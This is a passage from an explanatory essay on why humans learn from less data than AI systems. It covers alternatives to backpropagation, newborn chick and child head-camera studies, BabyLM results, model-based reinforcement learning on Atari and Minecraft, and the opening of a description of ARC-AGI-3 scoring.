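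*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) lists three reasons to doubt that the brain uses backpropagation. First, the connections that carry errors back must have the same strengths as the forward ones. Synapses pass signals in only one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths. Second, an error signal from the output has to reach every part of the network. Third, the forward and backward passes have to happen at separate times.

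These objections count against textbook backpropagation, but the brain might do something close to it. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer model of cortical circuits that approximates backpropagation by having one group of neurons carry ordinary signals and another simultaneously carry errors. Experiments in several species have found neurons that respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal expected, but they don't establish that these neurons are connected as in the model.

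In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose that the brain learns by a different principle from backpropagation, which they call prospective configuration. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the network's activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and the weights then change to make that activity more likely next time.

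Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has hurt its ear. It should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell.

Suppose that in a tiny network, the sight of the river activates one hidden neuron, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and every weight is 1. The bear predicts 1 for each but observes 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backpropagation lowers both the weight from the hidden neuron to the sound and the weight from the river to the hidden neuron. Lowering the second weight also reduces the smell prediction, although it was correct. If the weight changes are small, the smell prediction falls about half as much as the sound prediction.

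In prospective configuration, the hidden neuron's activity h changes first, to minimise the sum of the squared errors:

(h − 1)² + (h − 0)² + (h − 1)²

The terms come from the sight, the missing sound and the smell, so the minimum is at h = 2/3, the average of 1, 0 and 1. At that activity the network would predict too little smell, so it raises the weight from the hidden neuron to the smell and lowers the other two weights. The smell prediction now falls only a seventh as much as the sound prediction. The bear loses less of what it already knew, so it has less to relearn.

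Song and colleagues compared prospective configuration with backpropagation on standard machine learning tasks. Prospective configuration did better with few training examples, when the weights changed after every example instead of after a large batch, and when the network alternated between learning two tasks. The researchers also modeled an experiment in which people learned to associate a blue background with a push in one direction and a red background with a push in the other. When participants later felt the "blue" push in front of a red background, it changed how they moved on blue trials, as if they had inferred the missing context. A small network trained with prospective configuration showed the same effect, but one trained with backpropagation didn't.

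### Why these rules haven't replaced backpropagation

These machine learning tests were small. A practical drawback of prospective configuration is that the neurons need many steps to settle before each change to the weights. In predictive coding networks, the type Song and colleagues used, the correction from the output weakens as it passes from layer to layer. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, explain that if each step moves the activity by a fraction λ of the error, the first correction to reach a neuron k layers away is scaled by λ^k. If λ is 0.1, a correction that crosses ten layers shrinks to one ten-billionth of its size. They added direct connections from the output to earlier layers and trained networks with up to 128 layers, but only to recognise digits and clothes.

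Scaling up may also remove the advantage. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) studies predictive coding in networks that are much wider than they are deep. When weights were scaled to keep training stable, predictive coding's updates became almost the same as backpropagation's. Innocenti and colleagues point out that the brain is probably much wider than deep too, with 5,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron but only six layers in the cortex. That suggests how neurons could get the benefits of backpropagation using only local signals. But if the brain's updates are nearly the same as backpropagation's, they can't explain why the brain needs so much less data. Another stable setup might still keep the two methods' updates different, a question the paper leaves open. Its theory is for linear networks, and its experiments with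 more realistic ones lasted only 100 training steps, partly because the deepest networks needed up to 100,000 steps to settle.

Other biologically inspired rules still do worse than backpropagation in deep networks. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) send the output error directly to each layer through a small helper network. On photographs in 100 categories, an older, shallower network reached about 62% accuracy with this rule and 61% with backpropagation. A 32-layer network reached 50% with this rule, 68% with backpropagation, and only 15% with an earlier version of the rule.

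Hardware could be part of the reason. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) find that the largest systems all rely on backpropagation or close relatives, and note that AI chips are built for big, regular blocks of arithmetic, which suits backpropagation. Prospective configuration might run much faster on analog chips, where the settling would happen physically. That speed could make the method practical, but wouldn't show that it needs less data in a large model, which nobody has tested.

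### A video game without its cues

Dubey and colleagues measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a larger game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. They then changed the game's appearance or controls, but not its underlying structure, and had 120 new players try each version. Nobody told the players what the goal was.

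| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
| Dangerous things look pleasant and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 minutes |
| Many decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| The background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
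| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | About 3 minutes |
| The arrow keys work in reverse | About 3 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects are missing at once | Over 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and explored almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. They still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves left. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they struggled to finish despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

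The masked games might have been harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues ran their curiosity-driven program on versions of the smaller game with similar changes. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could be climbed made no significant difference to the program's performance. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because it was built on the assumption that the same pattern means the same thing everywhere.

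This is strong evidence that prior knowledge explains much of people's speed, but not all of it. In the smaller game, people needed 6,500 actions instead of 3,000 when new textures hid the usual cues. The program needed about 4 million either way, so the human advantage fell from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Those players still had other priors, such as expecting gravity. Nobody has found a way to remove them all, so we can't tell how much of the remaining advantage comes from a better learning algorithm.

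The experiment also doesn't separate inherited knowledge from what people learned earlier in life. People have to learn that keys open doors, but they may inherit the idea that the world consists of distinct objects, since infants have a basic version of it by two months. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the priors children acquire earliest matter most in the game. But a two-month-old has already been awake for several hundred hours, so early knowledge isn't necessarily inherited.

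Priors can also mislead. In another small game, players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

### Skills too new for evolution

Some skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Patel that people may see and walk well because of evolution, but they also learn mathematics and programming quickly, which suggests that they have a better way of learning in general. Patel and Byrnes make similar arguments. Patel points out that a pretrained model still needs hundreds of experts for each new skill, and Byrnes points out that people invented both farming and rockets with the same brain design.

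The argument rules out inherited knowledge of programming, but it doesn't rule out inherited priors that help with almost anything. Curiosity, splitting a scene into objects and expecting similar things to behave alike are useful to a programmer. The examples are also somewhat biased, because people invented programming languages and mathematical notation, and the versions that survived are the ones other people could learn. A game with its familiar cues removed is probably a fairer test of how people handle something new, and they found it very hard.

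The usual reply to Sutskever and Patel is that years of earlier learning prepared people for these skills. A programmer learning a second language already understands variables and loops. Even a beginning programmer has spent years learning to read, calculate and follow instructions. Mathematics also isn't quick to learn, since one hour per school day for 12 years adds up to about 2,000 hours.

That explains why the latest skill takes little data, but the earlier learning took little data too. At 2,000 words an hour, 2,000 hours of mathematics lessons contain about 4 million words, a small part of the 200 million tokens a person gets by adulthood. The whole education, including the years that made programming easy, has to come from those 200 million tokens and whatever the senses add. So we still have to explain why childhood learning takes so little data, and a good inherited prior and a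 better learning rule are both still possible explanations.

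## What do networks learn from the experience of an infant or a newborn chick?

Researchers can test whether an animal learns well because of its data by training a network on the same data. If the network learns as much as the animal did, the data were enough. If it learns less, the animal has a prior or a learning method that the network lacks. This test is hard to run for most animals, because nobody has a record of everything a child or a mouse has seen. Newborn chicks are an exception because they can walk and feed themselves on their first day, so researchers can hatch them in darkness and control everything they see from then on.

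### One object for a week

Justin Wood of Indiana University published the main chick experiment in 2013. He raised each chick alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object the chick saw was a shape on one of the screens, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on an object like this, meaning they try to stay near it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and a new one on the other, and measured how much time the chick spent near each. He showed the familiar object from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of which the chick had never seen. The chicks still preferred the familiar object, even though from most of the new angles, the new object's image was closer to what they had grown up seeing.

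*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine. A simulated chick wandered around it and turned its head at random while its camera took 80,000 pictures, ten per second. The study then used these pictures to train vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. These networks start with no built-in knowledge of objects or space. The training used no labels and pushed the networks to represent pictures similarly if they were taken within 300 milliseconds of each other, and differently otherwise. This works because a chick usually sees the same thing from one moment to the next.

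The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart using the network's descriptions. They trained the classifier on 11 ranges of angles and tested it on the twelfth. All the networks did at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest did worse than the others. The networks also matched the chicks when the classifier had learned from only one range.

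Whether the networks needed more data than a chick depends on whether we count distinct images or every presentation of them. A follow-up paper, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024), assumes that an animal takes in about ten images per second. At that rate, a chick that sleeps half the time would get about 3 million images in its first week, and the network's 80,000 would equal a little over two waking hours. But the transformers trained on each image 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, or 2.7 times what the chick would get in its week. Neither count shows the enormous gap that people find when they compare a chick with a network trained on millions of photographs.

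Unlike the chicks, however, the classifier learned from thousands of labelled pictures, including pictures of the second object, which the chicks had never seen before the test. Pandey, Wood and Wood also tried a version without labels. They trained the network to redraw the familiar object, and counted a trial as correct if it then redrew that object more accurately than the new one. This version scored 62.1%, where guessing gives 50%, but that doesn't show that the network is as good as a chick.

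The test with labels is also fairly easy. In the 2024 study, a 34-layer convolutional network, whose design builds in some assumptions about how images are laid out, scored 76.1% before any training. Training added only 4.2 points. It mattered much more in small networks. One with four layers rose from 52.5%, close to chance, to 77.2%. The networks that learned from the order of the pictures also tended to do well and badly on the same angles as the chicks, which suggests that the networks and chicks may rely on similar features. The networks didn't clearly need more data than the chicks, at least for describing an object in a way that still works from a new angle.

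### When the network has to act

Chicks have to decide where to go as well as recognise objects. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put 312 networks in control of simulated chicks. They trained each network by reinforcement learning for a million steps, with a reward for seeing something new or unexpected. Only 37% of the networks learned to stay near the object, compared with all the real chicks, and 5% recognised it from new angles, compared with 87% of the real chicks.

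A reward for novelty is a strange choice for imitating an animal that seeks out what it knows. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) used a better reward, which grew as the object filled more of the view. Almost all of the simulated chicks now learned to approach the object, but this experiment had a harder test. Real and simulated chicks grew up with one object in front of one background picture, and then had to recognise the object in front of other backgrounds. All the real chicks could do this, but none of the simulated ones could, because they had learned to approach the combination of object and background.

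Garimella and colleagues tried larger vision networks, a memory, an imitation of how the retina responds to change, and ten times as much training. They also gave the simulated chicks vision networks that other researchers had trained on large image collections, including one built to separate objects from backgrounds. None of this was enough. Some of the pretrained networks picked out the object correctly, but the part that chose the movements didn't use that information.

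This is some of the better evidence for the algorithmic explanation, because the data were closely matched and extra training didn't help. But the networks may have lacked only a prior. During training the object and its background always appeared together, so approaching the background earned just as much reward, and the networks couldn't tell from the data which of the two mattered. A chick born with a tendency to treat whatever moves together as one thing would get this right without a better learning rule, and Garimella and colleagues suggest that newborns use motion to separate objects from backgrounds.

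Other experiments suggest that chicks have priors. A LessWrong post, *Wood's new preprint on object permanence*, discusses a study that found, according to its title, that object permanence in newborn chicks "is robust against opposing evidence". Object permanence is the expectation that a hidden object still exists. A network that simply fits its data would presumably learn whatever rule objects in its chamber followed. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, however, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

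### Video from a child's head

Researchers can't control what a child sees, but they can record some of it. For SAYCam, three young children wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) uses 194 hours of video from one child, S, recorded when S was 6 to 30 months old. If S was awake for 11 hours a day, that is about 2.5% of S's waking hours in those two years. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) was an early attempt to train vision networks on SAYCam videos without labels.

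In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of S's video to train a network to match each frame with what someone was saying at the time. If people often say "ball" when a round thing is in view, the network's description of the word becomes similar to its description of the thing. To test the network, the researchers gave it a single word and four pictures, and it had to pick the picture that matched. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that a fairly ordinary network can learn some nouns from a small part of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of what words refer to.

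The network's score fell to about 35% when it was tested on ordinary photographs of objects instead of pictures from the same child's videos. The network also received transcripts, in which people had already divided the sound into words. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) notes that researchers still question how robust and general this kind of learning is.

Newer work uses BabyView, a larger and sharper collection of video from children. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of it from 34 children, equal to about three months of one child's waking life. Earlier vision methods had done much worse with video from children than with collections of photographs, perhaps because the camera shakes and children spend most of their time in a few rooms.

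The network receives one full frame and 10% of the patches of another frame, taken up to 450 milliseconds later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame already shows what things look like, so the few patches mainly add information about what has moved. Once the network is trained, the researchers can probe it by altering a patch. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they move one patch of the cup slightly and have the network predict the result. Whatever moves with the patch in the prediction belongs to the cup.

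With this method, the network could judge which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on human labels, though not as well as the best one. It also predicted almost perfectly what happens within a fraction of a second when a hand moves an object. V-JEPA 2, the video model from LeCun's slides, did equally well on this last test when trained on its usual million hours of video, but not when trained on BabyView alone.

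Aw and colleagues then trained the network on just 132 hours from one child, and it did about as well on most tasks. This held even when the network went through the recordings only once, in chronological order except for some shuffling within each day. That partly answers Byrnes's objection to methods that need hundreds of passes over the same data.

V-JEPA 2 was trained on the same video, so the improvement didn't come from the data. Part of it came from the training task, since hiding equal amounts of both frames worked substantially worse. Much of the rest came from how the researchers read out the network's knowledge, which was to move a patch and see what follows. With the simpler method they used for the other models, the network did only about as well as those models. The researchers designed the patch procedure themselves, but they suggest that evolution could have supplied something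 similar, since it is short enough to fit in a genome. On that view, the network needed a small, well-chosen prior rather than much more data.

The comparison with children is indirect, however, because Aw and colleagues had no matching tests of infants. They compared their network with other AI systems and assumed that people would score close to 100%. The network works with two frames at a time, so it can't track an object that has disappeared from view. It also can't name objects.

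### Language from 100 million words

For language, the closest equivalent is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger standard collection contains 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's books and 20 million from film subtitles, with the rest from adult conversation and simplified Wikipedia articles. Its size is reasonably close to the amount of language a child gets, but much of the content isn't what a child hears.

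A variant of LTG-BERT, a network designed for small amounts of text, won the 2023 round. It learned by filling in blanked-out words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to fill in blanks and to predict the next word. Models that went over the text more times also did better that year. For 2025 the organisers limited models to ten passes, partly because no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times, and partly to give teams with less compute a fair chance.

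*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores for that round. The score in the table is an average over tests of grammar, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT and GPT-2, an older standard design, under the new limit.

| Training text | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | GPT-2 | 49.1 |
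| 10 million words | GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 |
| 10 million words | 2025 winner, which blanks out the words it finds hardest | 58.3 |
| 100 million words | GPT-2 | 55.4 |
| 100 million words | GPT-BERT, best version | 63.0 |
| 100 million words | 2025 winner, a diffusion model | 58.4 |
| Up to 100 million words, with a teacher | 2025 winner | 54.4 |

A better design helped more than using ten times as much text. GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. But the 2025 winner in the 100-million-word category, which was trained to fill in text with varying amounts blanked out, scored almost five points less than the previous year's design.

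Many teams tried curriculum learning, which usually means training on easy material before harder material. It was the most popular approach again in 2025, but the best results came from changes to the network or the training task. Aw and colleagues also found that the order of the video made little difference. Perhaps a child needs easy material first for reasons that don't apply to a network, such as boredom.

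More compute on the same words didn't clearly help in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and score among the text-only models, although the relationship had been stronger the year before. This doesn't contradict the gains from compute in Slowrun, where the best entries made hundreds of passes, because the new rules allow only ten. Teams can still use larger networks because, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, the rules don't limit FLOP directly. Within the ten-pass limit, the 2025 results show that how a team used its compute mattered more than how much it used.

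*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which keeps the two word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) follows the round's rules and lets the model learn how to divide words into pieces, instead of fixing the pieces in advance. With 100 million words, learning the divisions raised one design's average score on six tests from 49.4 to 53.7, where guessing would give 42.9. A separate Chinese contest, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026), had a limit of 102 million words. Its overall winner also learned to predict how words are pronounced, which is information children get before they can read.

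These models come closest to people in grammar. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, some of the 2025 models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They do much worse on knowledge of the world. The improved model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* scored 55% on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing gives 50%. Given a description of objects being moved between boxes, it chose the right contents from five options 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

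The organisers considered testing the models with prompts, but found that in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the input, doesn't develop reliably with so little text. They cite evidence that the circuits it depends on appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while ten passes over 100 million words come to about 1.3 billion tokens. Models trained on 100 million words also fall well short of children on tests of conversational rules, such as giving enough information but not too much, according to a study that Charpentier and colleagues summarise.

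### Acting, looking and being spoken to

None of these experiments matches everything about an animal's experience. Chicks and children create much of their own data by moving, and part of the benefit is that they see things from more angles. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (2021) found that infants' views of objects are more varied than their parents'. *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play* (Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained on videos of people handling objects classified images better if they had learned to treat different views of an object as the same thing.

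*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) trained networks on the views of a simulated chick. The networks normally changed from grouping objects by colour to grouping them by shape, even though the chick's chamber contained only one object. They didn't make this change if the chick couldn't look around or move freely. The chick moved at random and the network only received its pictures, so the network needed varied views but didn't have to choose them.

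In other cases, choosing what to try can save a lot of data. Suppose a child wants to know how far a cup can stick out over the edge of a table before it falls, and there are 1,023 positions to try. The child can find the answer in ten trials by halving the range each time. Someone who watches other people put cups down at random has to wait until they have tried both the last safe position and the first unsafe one, which takes about 1,500 cups on average. No child is this systematic, and few real problems divide so neatly, but the example shows how a passive learner could need 150 times as much data even if it draws conclusions just as well.

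The simulated chicks that chose their own movements did much worse than the networks that only received pictures, which is surprising if choosing is so useful. Letting a network act doesn't help unless it also has a good way of deciding what to do. That could be a learned skill, or an inherited tendency to attend to moving objects, faces and whatever it can't yet predict.

A child can also ask questions and get answers. The 2025 BabyLM round tested a simple version of this by letting a larger language model act as a teacher. In the organisers' example, a GPT-2 student continued a text and the teacher rewrote the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student scored 54.1, slightly below the 55.4 of a GPT-2 trained without a teacher, but did somewhat better on measures of how humanlike it was. The winning entry, whose teacher graded the student's stories, scored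 54.4.

That is weak evidence against the value of conversation, because these teachers discussed only text. Parents often name what a child is holding or pointing at, which tells the child what the word refers to. A network trained on head-camera video receives the word and the picture together, but it can't point at something else to learn its name.

Training models on pictures as well as words has also been disappointing so far. No entry in the 2024 BabyLM round beat the organisers' own image-and-text models, and the only entry in 2025 scored below them. Work in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirms that models trained on both tend to do worse on language tests than models trained on text alone. The contest's design may be part of the reason, since it supplies ready-made image descriptions that limit what a model can learn from the pictures. But if children learn language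 from few words because they can also see, current methods don't yet give models the same benefit.

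## Can machines now learn a new task from as few trials as people?

Machines can now learn many computer games from as few trials as people need. Some programs do this by practising inside a learned model of the game. Others start with enough general knowledge to work out the rules from a few moves.

### A coin at the end of a corridor

The first route is model-based reinforcement learning, and a very small game shows how it works. A corridor has ten squares in a row. The player starts on square 1, presses left or right, and scores a point for reaching the coin on square 10, which ends the game. (Pressing left on square 1 does nothing.) A program that knows none of this goes through five steps:

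1. Act. The program presses buttons at random and takes 90 presses, on average, to reach the coin.
2. Store the experience. Each press becomes a record, such as "on square 9, pressed right, moved to square 10, scored 1".
3. Fit a world model. A network trains on the records until it can predict the next square and the score from the current square and the button.
4. Practise. The program plays games inside the world model and adjusts its estimate of how good each button is on each square.
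5. Act again. The program plays another real game with the better estimates. This adds new records, which correct the world model wherever it was wrong.

A simple model-free program skips steps 2 to 4. After each real press, it updates only its estimate for the button it just pressed on the square it was on. From the first coin, it learns only that pressing right is good on square 9. In the next game it learns that pressing right is good on square 8, because that leads to square 9, and so on back along the corridor. It needs about nine real games to learn which button to press on square 1. The model-based program can play eight of those nine games in its world model, so it can take the direct route in its second real game.

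Both programs get the same amount of practice, but the model-based one also has to train and run the world model, so it does more than nine times as much computing per real game. The extra computing is worthwhile if real trials are slow or dangerous, but not if they are easy to run.

The model's accuracy also limits how useful the practice is. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, a 15-step prediction is entirely right 86% of the time, and a 100-step prediction only 37% of the time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *EfficientZero V2* that even the 15 imagined steps used by an earlier program, DreamerV3, may be too many.

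### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of learning from few trials is Atari 100k, which gives a program 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the program gets a little under two hours of play per game. Researchers convert its score to a scale on which random play gets 0% and a person gets 100%. The human scores come from professional players in the original DQN research, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports that the players had the same limit on practice time for each game.

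DQN, the model-free network that did badly at Frostbite, averaged 220% on these games, with a median of 96%, but it had 500 times as much play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat people on both the mean and the median after two hours of play. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, raised the mean to 243% and the median to 129%.

EfficientZero V2 uses its world model to plan. Before a move, it picks a few candidate actions, predicts what would follow each, drops the less promising ones and looks further ahead with the rest. It then trains its network to choose the best of these actions directly next time. It also re-evaluates old records with its latest model, so it keeps learning from the same two hours of play. In simulated robot control, it predicts 32 states for each decision, or 3.2 million over 100,000 real steps. A rival program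 with similar scores predicts 9,216 states per decision.

The mean makes the program look better than it is, because a few games have no real ceiling.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | On the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 | 25% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
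| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

Breakout and Demon Attack account for about 40% of the total, and the mean score on the other 24 games is 154%. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games.

Several of its worst results are in games that need exploration. In Freeway, a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a busy road. *DyMoDreamer* explains that a program moving at random will almost certainly never get across within its two hours. A world model can't help the program practise for a reward it has never received. The corridor has the same problem if we lengthen it from ten squares to 100, because finding the first coin would then take about 9,900 random presses. A person who sees a chicken beside a road will probably try to get it across. But the world-model program DIAMOND also managed it within two hours, scoring 33, slightly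 more than the human player.

In Frostbite, Lake and colleagues' main example, EfficientZero V2 reached 25% on the human scale after two hours, and another program, BBF, reached 54%. Both did far better than DQN did after 924 hours. BBF uses a larger network and trains more on each record, and it averaged 225% across the 26 games without planning with a world model. So part of the progress on Atari, with or without a world model, came from using more compute on the same experience, as the scale explanation predicts.

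More recent programs haven't clearly improved on these averages. *DyMoDreamer* reports a mean of 157% and a median of 71%, ahead of the other world-model programs it was compared with, but EfficientZero V2 wasn't one of them. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a mean of 110% with one network that plays all the games, which is harder than training a separate network for each.

### Diamonds from recorded play

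Minecraft is a much larger game. To find a diamond, the player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, find and smelt iron, and then dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. DreamerV3 was the first program to learn this from scratch without human examples. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every copy of it found diamonds within 100 million steps of live play, which is about 1,400 hours at the game's normal speed.

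Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) gave it 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including their mouse and keyboard actions. The network first learned to predict the next frames of video from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they had completed a task, such as getting wood. Finally, it practised the tasks inside its own world model and became better at them than it had been when it only imitated the players.

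The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 new Minecraft worlds, for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron one in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. The best earlier program trained without live play, OpenAI's VPT, had learned from 270,000 hours of video and rarely got further than making sticks. Google had pretrained Gemma 3 on far more data than Dreamer 4 received, but a program built on Gemma 3 and trained on the same kind of recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of the worlds.

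Dreamer 4 is much more data-efficient than VPT, but it's hard to say how it compares with a person. The 20 minutes is how long an experienced player takes to find a diamond, and doesn't include the time spent learning the game. Dreamer 4 also had to learn to see from the same recordings it learned the game from. Those 2,541 hours of recordings equal about 230 days of a small child's waking life, which doesn't sound like a lot for learning both vision and Minecraft. But it succeeded in only one in 140 hour-long attempts, and the researchers told it which task to attempt next during the test, so it didn't have to work out the order of the steps.

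Its world model is good enough that when Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it instead of the real game, the person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and the objects a player is carrying sometimes turn into other things.

Perhaps the most useful result for other fields is that the model can learn mostly from video without recorded actions. The researchers trained a version on all the video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of how well it predicted the effects of an action, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from using all the action data. Video of people doing things is plentiful, but few recordings include their exact movements. A robot might therefore learn most of what it needs from video, with much less data from its own body.

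### Does imagined practice count as experience?

Byrnes's objection to repeated passes over the same text also applies to imagined practice. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Suppose someone showed that it needed only 100 of those games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest. Byrnes says he would find that interesting but would still care about the 40 million, because that number is an important fact about how the system learns. People become good at chess after far fewer games, even counting the games they imagine.

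By his count, the model-based program in the corridor has gained nothing, because its one real game and eight imagined ones add up to the nine games a model-free program needs. EfficientZero V2's total would also be much higher than two hours if we included the time it spends in its model.

An engineer whose robot breaks cups while learning cares only about how many real trials it needs. But Byrnes is right that we can't ignore millions of imagined steps when we ask whether machines have an algorithm as good as the brain's. As with repeated text, we then also have to count whatever the brain does with each real experience.

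Compute gives a rough way to compare them. Training on one Atari game took *Mixture-of-World Models* about 3.5 hours on a machine with RTX 4090 gaming cards. One such card can do at most about 10^18 FLOP in that time. On the central estimate, a human brain does about 7 × 10^18 FLOP in two hours of play. It would take seven cards running at full speed to match that, so the program probably did no more computing than a person's brain does while learning the game. (On the low estimate of the brain's compute, even a single card could do more.)

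So the large number of imagined games doesn't by itself show that the program is wasteful. Byrnes could reply that whatever the brain does instead of imagining those games is the algorithm he thinks is missing, and the calculation doesn't rule that out.

### Building in objects and goals

The Atari programs also have to learn that the screen contains objects. Tsividis and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested a program that starts with that knowledge. It is built on the assumptions that a game consists of objects of different kinds, that something happens when two objects touch, that some objects may move with a purpose, and that the player wins by meeting some condition. It searches for the rules that best explain what has happened in the game, tries out objects whose effects are still uncertain, and plans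 with the rules it has found. On 90 simple Atari-style games, it learned about as fast as people did, within minutes of play.

To see why such a prior helps so much, suppose a game has five kinds of object, and touching each kind can block the player, kill the player or score a point. There are 3^5, or 243, possible sets of rules, but a player who knows that all objects of one kind behave alike needs only five touches to find the right one. A program given only coloured dots would first have to learn which dots belong together, and then that one red square behaves like the next.

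This fits Dubey and colleagues' finding that people slow down a lot when a game's objects are hidden. If adding the prior speeds up a machine and removing it slows people down, the prior must account for much of the difference between them.

Tsividis and colleagues gave their program a big advantage, however. It received the objects and their positions directly, so it didn't have to learn to see, and it described rules in much the same language that the researchers had used to write the games. The correct rules were always among those it could consider. This is a fair test of how much a good prior helps, but it doesn't show how a machine could get one for the real world, where nobody has written down all the kinds of object and what they do. Pretraining is the obvious candidate for providing such a prior.

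### Games without instructions

The second route is in-context learning by a pretrained language model. Until recently it was unclear how far this went beyond copying a pattern or using an unfamiliar software library. The best test so far is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

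*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers used only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, simple geometry, gravity and the fact that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar objects such as keys. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To keep companies from training on the games, the foundation made only 25 of them public.

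The score depends on how many actions a player takes in the game. A move, a click or an undo counts as an action, but thinking doesn't, however long it takes. For each level, the foundation compares the AI's number of actions with the median for the people who completed that level, and squares the ratio:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

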